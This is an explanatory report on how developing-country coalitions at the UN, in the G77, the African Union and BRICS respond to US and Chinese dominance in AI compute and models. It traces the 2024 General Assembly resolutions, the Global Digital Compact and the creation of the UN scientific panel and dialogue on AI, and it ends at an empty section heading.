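# How developing countries respond collectively to AI dominance through the UN, the G77, the African Union and BRICS

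## The AI-dominant state and the coalitions that respond to it

Developing countries hold most of the seats at the United Nations (UN), but they own little of the hardware that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on and build few of its leading systems. US companies build most of those systems, and Chinese companies build most of the rest. Over the past few years, developing countries have responded to this imbalance largely in groups. At the UN, they negotiate as the Group of 77 (G77) and China. African states have adopted a common AI strategy through the African Union, and the BRICS countries, a club of large emerging economies, take common positions on AI at their summits. The South Centre, a think tank founded by developing countries, described the worry behind these efforts in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026): countries without the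 means to build AI may become permanently dependent on foreign systems, including some trained on those countries' own data. It is much less clear whether these groups can change what the leading state does or only object to it.

### How far a few countries and firms lead

The lead is widest in compute, the capacity of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The rest of the world has had less than a fifth. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds roughly a quarter, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners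 Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies own just over 5%. The 10% figure for China draws on customs records and domestic production, while the 5% figure counts what Chinese firms own and leaves out smuggled chips.

China is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute in 2026 as Nvidia, the American market leader. By 2028 that figure could be around 1% if Huawei cannot get memory chips from abroad.

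The gap is smaller in the models themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's AI institute, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 1 each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The list is hand-picked, so it may miss smaller efforts. In March 2026 the best American model led by only 2.7% on the performance measure in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). A country can evidently build a model close to the best with far less compute, but compute also limits how many people its companies can serve and how many experiments they can run.

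Estimates of American and Chinese shares of AI use depend heavily on which users are counted. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study of web traffic from 135 countries for the think tank RAND, estimates that American chatbots received about 93% of visits in August 2025. Chinese chatbots gained most in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. By contrast, software developers on OpenRouter, a platform offering models from many companies, sent about 48% of their requests to Chinese models in one week of October 2026, against 40.3% to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Developers choose Chinese models largely because they cost less. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents for an amount of text input that costs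 $2 to $4 with leading American models. These low prices bring in little money, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Many people in developing countries use none of these products. Microsoft (2026) estimated that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North (richer countries) used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South (developing countries). The gap had widened. Rates vary widely between countries, and the highest in the world, 70.1%, was in the United Arab Emirates, a BRICS member.

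An AI-dominant state has a lead in chips, computing power and models that makes other countries depend on it and that they cannot soon match. The United States is dominant over every other country, with China a partial exception because its models are so close to American ones. China is dominant over most developing countries, which could not build what it sells or gives away, but not over the United States.

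### What such a state can do to others

The most direct way for a state to use its AI dominance is to cut off other countries' access. According to Epoch AI, when Washington tightened its export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official Nvidia exports to China paused and Huawei became the leading source of AI computing power there. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell China a more advanced chip, the H200. The American government could both cut off access and restore it. China could fall back on Huawei, but most countries have no chip industry.

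A government could in principle do the same with models by ordering its companies to stop serving customers in a given country. Customers who reach a model over the internet would lose access at once. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give more protection because a copy keeps working after its maker withdraws. But even open models often depend on proprietary infrastructure for hosting and distribution, as two networks of Southern civil society groups pointed out in a joint statement reported in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026).

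Setting terms is less dramatic but probably matters more from day to day. A dominant state's companies choose their prices, which languages they support well, what they do with customers' data and which safety tests they run, and their government decides how far to regulate these choices. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a commentary from the London policy institute Chatham House, says most countries face a choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, and argues that dependence also reduces their influence over standards. If a dominant state declines to make rules, other countries have to live with whatever its companies decide, even if it never threatens anyone.

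### The coalitions

The Group of 77 (G77), the largest of the blocs, dates from 15 June 1964, when 77 developing countries signed a joint declaration at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). It now has 134 members, compared with the UN's 193. Bernama reported that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, put their share of the world's population at over 80% when Uruguay took the group's one-year chair for 2026. The group counts China among the 134, but China describes itself as a partner, so the bloc speaks as "the G77 and China".

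The G77 decides everything by consensus, so in principle any member can block a position, but in practice few take part. *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (Max-Otto Baumann and Anna Novoselova, Global Observatory, 2024) drew on interviews with UN delegates and an analysis of votes, and found a core of perhaps 10 to 30 active states. Many of the others have only a handful of diplomats in New York, and because the group accepts no written comments, a country that cannot send someone to a meeting has no say. Even so, in an average year over the previous decade, only about 10% of members voted against the group's majority in the General Assembly, and most of them were small island states under outside pressure.

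African states act through two overlapping bodies. The African Group consists of the 54 African states at the UN, which coordinate their positions in negotiations and make up two-fifths of the G77. The African Union has 55 members because it also includes the Sahrawi Republic, which has no UN seat. The Union's heads of state decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The Union can impose sanctions on members that ignore its decisions, a power that neither the G77 nor BRICS has.

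BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. According to BRICS Brasil, the website of its 2025 presidency, the group has eleven members, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and decides by consensus. Saudi Arabia's status is uncertain. The introduction to *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), which leaders adopted in New Delhi in September, refers to eleven members but names only ten and omits Saudi Arabia. BRICS has no founding treaty, and its declarations do not legally bind even the leaders who adopt them.

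The three blocs share many members. Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa belong to all three, and Russia is the only BRICS country outside the G77. No bloc can compel an outsider to do anything, and the G77 sometimes cannot keep its own members united. At the UN's food agency in Rome, the chair put forward an official candidate from Venezuela, but members backed someone from the Global North instead, according to Global Observatory.

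China's position is odd because it helps BRICS and the G77 draft their complaints about the concentration of AI, yet it is one of the two countries where AI is concentrated. It is the world's second AI power and a founding member of BRICS, whose presidency it takes over in 2027. Baumann and Novoselova found that in the G77 it has gone from silent observer to something like a "big brother".

### How the General Assembly works

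Developing countries respond to AI dominance mostly through the UN General Assembly because each state there has one vote, whatever its wealth. Most resolutions pass with a simple majority of those voting yes or no, but certain important questions, such as the budget, need two-thirds. If every state voted, two-thirds would be 129 votes, which a united G77 could reach alone.

Most drafts begin in one of six Main Committees, and all 193 members sit in each. The First Committee handles disarmament, the Second economic matters, and the Third social questions and human rights. A committee passes its text to the plenary, the full Assembly, which usually confirms the committee's decision. Sponsors can also bring a draft straight to the plenary.

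If no state asks for a vote, the chair declares the text adopted without one. States often call this consensus, but it means only that nobody objected strongly enough to force a vote, and a government may still read out its reservations afterwards. Any state can ask for a recorded vote, after which the UN publishes every yes, no and abstention, and governments often explain their votes. Refusing consensus is itself a signal, because it makes every other government take a public position.

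With few exceptions, the UN Charter lets the General Assembly only make recommendations, so the resolutions on AI that it passed in 2024 bind no state. The exceptions concern the UN's own affairs. The Assembly sets each member's contribution to the budget, elects members of other organs and creates new bodies. A majority can therefore create an AI forum that the dominant state dislikes. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance was created by such a resolution, so a new Secretary-General could not abolish it alone, though Chatham House warns that one could neglect it. The Assembly cannot force states to attend, or even to pay their dues. In Global Times' *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, the leaders deplore the deliberate withholding of assessed contributions, the dues that members are legally obliged to pay. Only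 the Security Council can issue binding orders to states on matters of peace and security, and the United States and China both hold a veto there.

### Degrees of influence and the test for constraint

A coalition can affect a dominant state to five degrees:

1. Registering protest. The coalition puts its objection on record in a vote, a speech or a declaration, and the dominant state carries on.
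2. Setting the agenda. The coalition makes an international body take up a subject, or creates a body for it, and the dominant state has to answer or stay away.
3. Winning a concession. The dominant state grants something it had been refusing, such as money, training, a seat or a phrase in a text.
4. Raising the cost of an action. The dominant state remains free to act but pays for it in lost contracts, scarcer minerals, a worse reputation or less help from its allies.
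5. Binding the dominant state. The state comes under a legal obligation, normally by joining a treaty.

These do not form a strict ranking, because a state can sign a treaty and break it, and a threat to buy elsewhere may have more effect than any legal text. A response counts as constraint only if it leads the dominant state to act differently from how it would otherwise have acted. Protest and agenda-setting do not meet that standard by themselves, though they may help make constraint possible later. Even a small concession meets it, while higher costs do so only once they are high enough to change a decision.

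The test is what the state would have done without the coalition. The UN General Assembly has asked the United States almost every year since 1992 to end its embargo on Cuba, including by 165 votes to 7 in October 2025, but the embargo remains. *Los BRICS comprometidos con un mundo multipolar* (2026), a dispatch from the Cuban state news agency ACN, reports that the BRICS leaders condemned the tightening of the embargo in September 2026 and called for compliance with the Assembly's resolutions. Washington would almost certainly have kept the embargo if the Assembly had never voted, so the votes amount to protest.

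Few cases are this clear, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the coalition had stayed silent. The best evidence is a plan that a government drops after the coalition acts, or an official record that gives the coalition's opposition as the reason. Compliance alone is weak evidence, because a state may have intended to act that way anyway. This is a particular problem when the state sponsored the text, as the United States did with one of the 2024 resolutions on AI. A coalition's influence can also be missed, since a government may never attempt something because it expects resistance, and that decision would not appear in any voting record.

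### Whether coalitions can do more than protest

Much of the disagreement is about whether the dominant state needs anything that the coalitions can withhold. Those who think coalitions can constrain it say that it does. The civil society networks in Lean's report argue that developing countries supply the AI economy with cheap labour for training models, critical minerals, land, energy and water. Their citizens are also the largest group of people who do not yet use AI, and so the largest group of future customers. The October figures from OpenRouter suggest that these customers now have an alternative, so a dominant state that sets harsh terms may lose them to its rival, and would lose more if they moved together. Coalitions can also use their votes. In 2023 the African Group led developing countries in passing a resolution, by 125 to 48, that set up a committee to begin work on a binding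 framework for international tax cooperation. Rich states had tried for years to leave tax to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich. Global Observatory reports that many of them saw the vote as a "loss of control". If developing countries can do this on tax, which governments guard closely, they could do it on AI.

The opposing case is that resolutions do not redistribute chips, and a state with most of the world's compute can refuse requests with little consequence. The White House's 2025 AI plan made keeping the American lead an explicit aim, so the coalitions are asking Washington to give up the lead it wants to keep. They are also poorly suited to a long contest. They work by consensus, so any determined member, including China, can hold back a common position. Their members also want different things. For example, the Emirates are rich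 and have many AI users, unlike most of the African Group. Each member can do better, at least for a while, by making its own deal for chips or data centres. Buying from China would change the supplier but leave them dependent. Even the tax vote decided only where states would negotiate, not what they would sign. Chatham House, which supports the UN's dialogue on AI, accepts that the dialogue "cannot impose binding constraints on the US or China", and expects it to be most useful in helping the other countries work with one another.

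## The 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI and the Global Digital Compact

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States in March and one led by China in July. In September world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology with a chapter on AI. The Assembly adopted all three texts without a vote. Developing countries helped shape the wording of each, but the value of that depends on how a text is negotiated before it reaches the Assembly.

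### From draft to adoption

A state sponsors a resolution by writing a draft and sending it to the other states' missions in New York. It then holds informal consultations, where delegations propose changes line by line, and circulates revised drafts until no objections remain. This can go quickly. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the debate, the sponsors of a 2023 resolution on missing people shared a first draft on 18 May, held a meeting open to all member states on 26 May and sent out a revision on 9 June.

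Small states get the most from this stage because a delegation can propose any wording without publishing a position, and a sponsor that wants unanimity has a reason to listen. The United States wanted unanimity. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that when Washington circulated its draft on 13 December 2023, the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called the goal of winning over all 193 members "crazily ambitious". American diplomats said they chose the General Assembly over the smaller Security Council to involve countries beyond the major powers. Over the next three months they took comments from 120 countries, and an official quoted in FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution* spoke of thousands of edits.

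The adopted text includes some edits from developing countries. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) mentions new language on the threat to jobs, and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access to AI. The resolution has a paragraph on studying AI's effects on labour markets and supporting workers, "especially in developing countries". It doesn't mention electricity or broadband, only "digital infrastructure connectivity" and "major structural impediments". Negotiators presumably replaced the specific demand with a general one that nobody would oppose.

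The main disadvantage for a weak state is that the sponsor controls the text. The sponsor chooses the subject, decides which suggestions to accept and says when the talks are over, while other states edit its proposal. Following the talks also takes staff, which many G77 missions lack. The American mission had dozens of people reading drafts through the night. By late 2023 the United States, which had the largest lead in AI, was also using AI to read drafts in minutes and flag wording that authoritarian governments were trying to slip into UN proposals.

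Once the sponsor is satisfied, it submits the draft, and the UN publishes it with the names of the states that back it. Other states can add their names until adoption. The United States submitted its draft on 11 March 2024 with 55 names and had 123 when the Assembly adopted it ten days later. A small state that signs gains some goodwill with the sponsor, but it then becomes awkward for that state to complain about the text. Signing at this stage also comes too late to change much. The Assembly adopted China's draft on 1 July with the same wording China had submitted on 25 June.

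At the final stage, adoption, the right to ask for a vote gives a small state only a little leverage. A lone objector can only prevent unanimity, and must do so publicly, against the sponsor and every state that signed on. China's objection would have mattered far more, and Thomas-Greenfield sought Beijing's support from December. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reports that China joined at the last minute.

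Sponsors usually soften a resolution's language to win unanimous support. According to Axios, the American draft of December condemned misuse of AI that undermines peace and human rights, and would have required governments to let outsiders report flaws in AI systems. The adopted text contains no condemnations. In it, the Assembly recognises that misuse poses risks and encourages states to promote ways of reporting flaws.

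### The two resolutions clause by clause

The United States led the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), resolution 78/265, and China led its *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), resolution 78/311. Neither covers military AI. The two texts overlap considerably because the Chinese drafters borrowed from the American one, but they differ in emphasis.

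| Subject | 78/265 (United States, March 2024) | 78/311 (China, July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Encourages testing before release, reporting of incidents, labels on AI-generated content, risk monitoring and human oversight | Repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" but lists no testing or reporting measures |
| Human rights | Calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Emphasises that states must respect human rights, in a paragraph about cooperation |
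| Capacity-building | One long paragraph, covering skills, funding, data and computing resources | The subject of the whole text: training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres, help with national strategies |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Business environment | Recognises a need for collaboration to provide a "non-discriminatory" one | Calls upon the international community to provide one |

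The American resolution covers safety and human rights in much more detail than the Chinese one. The Chinese drafters copied its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI but dropped three items, including "privacy preserving", and their July resolution never uses the word "privacy". The July text better suits governments that want little outside comment on how they use AI at home.

The Chinese text goes further than the American one on capacity-building in most respects. It includes more kinds of help and says that help should follow each developing country's own needs and priorities. But it never mentions computing power, where the gap between countries is widest. The American text mentions it once, in a clause about enabling developing countries to "harness data and compute resources". Neither resolution specifies an amount of funding or a deadline for any state to provide it.

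Analysts at the South Centre had reservations about the American text in particular. Munoz Tellez (2024), in *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it called for narrower divides, more capacity and more finance without proposing how to achieve them. She also faulted it for failing to endorse open research and open-source software, which she considers the best protection against AI's risks. The Chinese text does better on open source. Its preamble notes the "positive benefits" of open-source software, open models and open data, as well as the potential risks. Correa (2024), in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, calls this a crucial element, since developing countries can adapt open models without building their own. The language on openness also suits China, whose companies have made open models their main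 way into those countries.

Developing countries have long demanded technology transfer, but they gained nothing on it here. "On mutually agreed terms" means that the owner of a technology decides whether to share it and at what price, as it could without a resolution. The Chinese text also ties its call for equal opportunities in AI to respect for intellectual property. China sells AI too, so its interests on this point are closer to those of the United States than to those of most of the G77.

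### Why Washington could sign China's text

China first submitted its draft with 27 other states. Half of the 28 sponsors were African and none was Western. They included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, all then under American sanctions. By the day of adoption, the draft had 143 sponsors, including the United States, Britain and Japan, according to the UN General Assembly's record. Russia, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela sponsored it but had not sponsored the American text in March. India, Argentina and the Philippines sponsored only the American text.

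Many developing countries co-sponsored both resolutions, and Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were among the first sponsors of each. They did not have to choose between the United States and China, and the rivalry between the two led to a second resolution on the subject these countries cared about most. China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a report from China's state news agency, describes four rounds of consultations as well as bilateral talks, and quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, saying that China took on members' "reasonable views and suggestions".

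The United States could support resolution 78/311 because the text committed it to so little. Of the resolution's 15 numbered paragraphs, five open with "encourages" and six with the firmer "calls upon", but neither phrase creates a duty, since the General Assembly can only make recommendations to states. Only the last paragraph gives an instruction. It requires the Secretary-General to report on the challenges developing countries face in AI capacity-building "within existing resources", meaning with no extra budget. Qualifiers such as "where appropriate", "voluntary" and "in line with their national circumstances" weaken the other paragraphs further.

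The clause on a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" uses nearly the same words as the American resolution, where they appeared among provisions on competition and small businesses. China moved them into a paragraph of their own and put "calls upon" in front. American export controls deliberately discriminate against China, but Washington would have had trouble objecting to a phrase it had sponsored three months earlier, and could go on reading it as a statement about open markets.

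On 21 June, ten days before the resolution was adopted, the US Treasury proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that Fu, speaking within hours of the adoption, thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the negotiations and then attacked the rule. "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions," he said, adding that China did not think American actions fostered an inclusive business environment. The Treasury still issued the final rule that October, although the United States had backed the resolution.

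Another phrase in the Chinese text probably worked the same way. The preamble notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. Developing countries often use similar words about unilateral coercive measures, the UN's term for sanctions that states impose without Security Council authorization. A sanctioned country could read the line as criticism of the United States, while the United States, which considers its sanctions lawful, could read it as referring to other states.

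### The Global Digital Compact and the G77

Member states negotiated the Compact over the same months, but no single government sponsored it. The ambassadors of Zambia and Sweden ran the talks as co-facilitators and wrote the drafts, so a developing country shared in the drafting. This mattered to the Group of 77 (2024), which complained in February 2024 that the Compact's outline had only a placeholder for AI and insisted that the American resolution, still under negotiation, should not "preempt" the Compact.

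The group brought a long list to those talks. On AI it wanted a leading role for the UN, equal participation by all countries, and help with skills and technology. It also asked for:

- commitments specific enough to measure, and monitoring of the finance, technology and training that developing countries actually received;
- international rules on data that would prevent monopolies;
- a reference to the obstacles they face in getting technology, including unilateral coercive measures;
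- a place for the right to development and for the governance of the internet.

Surasky (2024), who traced the G77's digital positions over several years, found them too general to act on and blamed the group's mixed membership and weak institutions. A 2022 ministerial declaration, for example, listed AI with data protection, connectivity, technology transfer and several other subjects, with little indication of which mattered most. The positions did at least give the group an agenda to start from.

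By May the co-facilitators had cut the draft from more than 70 pages to 13. The Group of 77 praised them for this, noted that "several key aspects" of its position were in the text, and said it would have to look more closely. A shorter text is easier to adopt and has less room for specific promises. In the 15 May version of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), one of the five objectives was "responsible and equitable international data governance". The United Nations draft of 26 June changed this to "equitable and interoperable data governance". Removing "international" took out much of the G77's demand for international rules. In the end, the group got a UN working group to discuss data governance.

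The most tangible results were on AI. The Compact commits member states to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, and the Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The Compact also promises partnerships on training and on access to open models, data and computing power. States asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, which tracks the commitment. They promised no money themselves and looked mainly to companies and philanthropists for funding.

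The G77 got less from the Global Digital Compact than had been proposed earlier. Alison Gillwald, a South African researcher on digital policy, told the South African news site TechCentral that negotiators had removed a solidarity fund for infrastructure and another fund before the final version. She thought such compromises had weakened the document because it no longer dealt with the inequalities behind the digital divide.

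The Compact still came close to losing its consensus at the last moment. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, the main agreement of the UN summit that September. When the Pact came up for adoption on 22 September, Russia proposed an amendment against UN interference in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. The Pact and the Compact were then adopted without a vote. Reopening the text would have put at risk what African negotiators had won in it, so the African states used their numbers to protect it, even against a BRICS member.

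### What the consensus was worth

The sponsors presented unanimity as an achievement in itself. After the March adoption, Thomas-Greenfield said all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", and *China Daily* described the Chinese resolution adopted in July as proof of widespread agreement on AI governance. Sceptics see little in either text. Bloomberg called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic", and *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, points out that the March text creates no rules, governance body or process for drafting a treaty.

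Signing does not seem to have required any state to give anything up. China, whose use of AI for surveillance Washington has long criticised, sponsored a resolution calling on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The United States sponsored one calling for a non-discriminatory business environment while it was preparing to restrict investment in Chinese AI. Governments that expected to change their policies would have fought harder over those words. On this evidence, the sceptics are mostly right about the two powers' conduct. The number of sponsors tells us little, because a text that 143 states willingly sign within a week is unlikely to require much of any of them.

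A better argument for these texts is that diplomats reuse them. Once the Assembly has adopted a phrase without a vote, a delegation can put it into the next draft and challenge others to explain why they no longer accept it. China did this with the business-environment clause. ARTICLE 19's *UN*, a statement from civil society groups, acknowledged that the March resolution had no enforcement mechanism, but argued that states could use its unanimous adoption to work towards global limits on AI. At the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, the Group of 77 called the 2024 resolutions "landmark" and based its case on them.

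Agreed language can hold weak states back as well. The phrase "on mutually agreed terms" passed from the March resolution into the July one as easily as the clause China wanted. A developing country that asks for compulsory sharing of technology now has to argue against words it has accepted twice. Vague texts also encourage supporters to read too much into them. Correa, for example, credits resolution 78/311 with a call for international agreements on AI governance and for frameworks against misuse such as cyberattacks, but the resolution contains neither.

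Follow-up to the Chinese resolution has come mainly from China. It held its first AI capacity-building workshop in Shanghai in September 2024, and that month promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. In December, China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building at the UN. The training benefits the officials who attend, but China would probably have offered much of this anyway. It had announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before either resolution was adopted, and training foreign officials helps it win friends and customers.

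The UN's proposed funding for AI capacity-building is much smaller than the need. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the report by Secretary-General António Guterres that the Compact requested, proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would start with countries that have unreliable power and connections, almost no computing capacity and few trained people. Over two to four years it would help some of them reach a basic level of skills, data, computing and models, enough to run pilot projects and adapt existing systems. In 2024, 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy, and among the least developed countries the figure was 84%.

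The report proposes only voluntary sources of income. Governments and foundations would provide the core. Large technology platforms might donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, an idea modelled loosely on the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. Creditors could forgive debt if the debtor spent the equivalent on AI. The report also warns that several pledges others had already made had no clear source of funding. Even if a $60 billion fund announced for Africa covered the whole continent, it adds, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing.

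This was a partial win for the G77. Its members had got the Secretary-General to put a figure on the gap and submit a proposal to the Assembly, but rich states remained free to give nothing. In September 2025, about a year after the Compact's adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) told a UN meeting that access to AI and its benefits "remain highly uneven".

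## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

The Global Digital Compact's promises of money stayed vague, but the scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that it promised were both operating within two years. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) makes the fullest case for both. It is the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that Secretary-General Guterres convened in October 2023.

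### Countries outside the existing initiatives

The Advisory Body counted the states that had joined each of seven AI initiatives launched by governments outside the UN between 2019 and 2024. The sample included the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and a statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies. Only the G7 members had joined all seven initiatives, and 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every state in the UN's Western group had joined at least one.

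The count makes the gap look somewhat wider than it was. Only G7 members could join a G7 statement, and the Advisory Body left out the worldwide texts, namely UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Still, most African governments had no part in any of the agreements richer states were using to settle common principles for AI.

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

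- an international scientific panel;
- a policy dialogue twice a year;
- an exchange for AI standards;
- a network of capacity-building centres;
- a global fund for AI;
- a framework for training data;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

It did not recommend an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, though it thought governments might need one if the risks became more acute. None of the world's 100 leading computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, but the members thought it "unrealistic" to promise access to computing power that even the richest countries struggle to get.

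### How the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue

The Compact left open what the Panel and the Dialogue would do, who would sit on the Panel and how it would report. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), settled these points. Its wording differs from that of the 2024 AI resolutions. Most of its main paragraphs open with verbs such as "establishes", "decides" and "requests", because the Assembly can decide the UN's own affairs. Only the Assembly can end a body it has created, so no government can close one down alone.

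The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the eight-month negotiations, and Kenya negotiated for the G77. The two ambassadors gave up many of their large ambitions between their early drafts and the adopted text. They started from the United Nations' February *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The May draft added a new standing body of the General Assembly called the Plenary on AI, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

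| Subject | Earlier drafts | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's work | Assessments, a watch on future developments and early warnings (February) | One annual report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus thematic briefs |
| Choice of members | A committee of 20, half of them elected by the Plenary on AI (May) | The Secretary-General recommends 40 names and the Assembly appoints them |
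| Link to the Assembly | The Plenary on AI, meeting twice a year (May) | Updates from the Panel's co-chairs up to twice a year |
| Result of the Dialogue | A declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt (May) | A summary by the co-chairs, then consultations on "common understandings" |
| Military AI | No explicit exclusion (February) | Excluded |

The G77 and China objected to these changes and told other delegations in June that they could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary from a human rights organisation. They wanted governments to lead, and they wanted institutions that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. Global Partners Digital, by contrast, worried that the June draft already gave governments too much control over the choice of experts and left civil society too little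 room.

The passages on capacity-building grew after the G77's refusal. In the 4 June version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Dialogue's agenda mentioned the subject only as "capacity gaps". The final resolution adds access to AI applications and training in high-performance computing for developing countries, and encourages UN agencies to provide tailored help. The timing suggests that the refusal led to these additions, although the drafts do not show who asked for which changes.

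The G77 had less success in shaping what the Dialogue would produce. On 17 July, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain circulated a fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning the text would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde, 2025). That draft provided for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" on AI governance. The adopted text provides for consultations instead and drops the declaration, so at least one delegation presumably objected. It also tells the Secretary-General to consider candidates nominated by states, as the G77 had wanted, and limits each nationality to two panel seats, a rule the July draft had dropped.

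The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Group of 77 said it had shown "considerable flexibility", but that this should not be mistaken for a willingness to compromise on its priorities, which included a clear outcome for the Dialogue. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the same morning the United States forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1. The United States was evidently willing to stand alone that day, but it did not force a vote on the AI resolution.

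The United States objected to the Panel in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed its members. It called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", demanded a vote and lost by 117 to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The vote was only on the appointments, as the Panel had already existed in law for almost six months.

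The future of both bodies is uncertain. Under the resolution, the Assembly may decide on it when it reviews the Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, before the panel members' terms end in February 2029. The Dialogue is supposed to meet every year, but the resolution names a place only for 2026 and 2027, and experts at a Brookings Institution discussion took this to mean that it has a mandate for just one more meeting. If they are right, opponents could end the Dialogue by stalling its renewal, which is much easier than winning a vote to abolish it. The G77 has enough votes to renew it if its members turn up and agree.

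### The forty members

The Secretary-General published an open call, received more than 2,600 candidacies and recommended 40 people for the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, promise not to take instructions from any government and must disclose conflicts of interest. Ukraine abstained in the February vote and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate.

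The names and countries listed in the Panel's first report allow a comparison with the UN's membership:

| UN regional group | Member states | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others (including the United States) | 29 | 15 |

The Western group makes up 15% of the UN's member states but holds 38% of the Panel's seats. G77 countries make up more than two-thirds of the General Assembly but have 19 members, just under half the Panel, even when China's two are included. Developing countries are still far better represented on the Panel than in the initiatives that the Advisory Body counted. The Group of 77 welcomed the geographical spread and regretted only that there had been a vote. No nationality can have more than two members, a limit that the United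 States, China and Germany have each reached. A Panel chosen purely for technical reputation would probably have had many more Americans.

### What the Panel found

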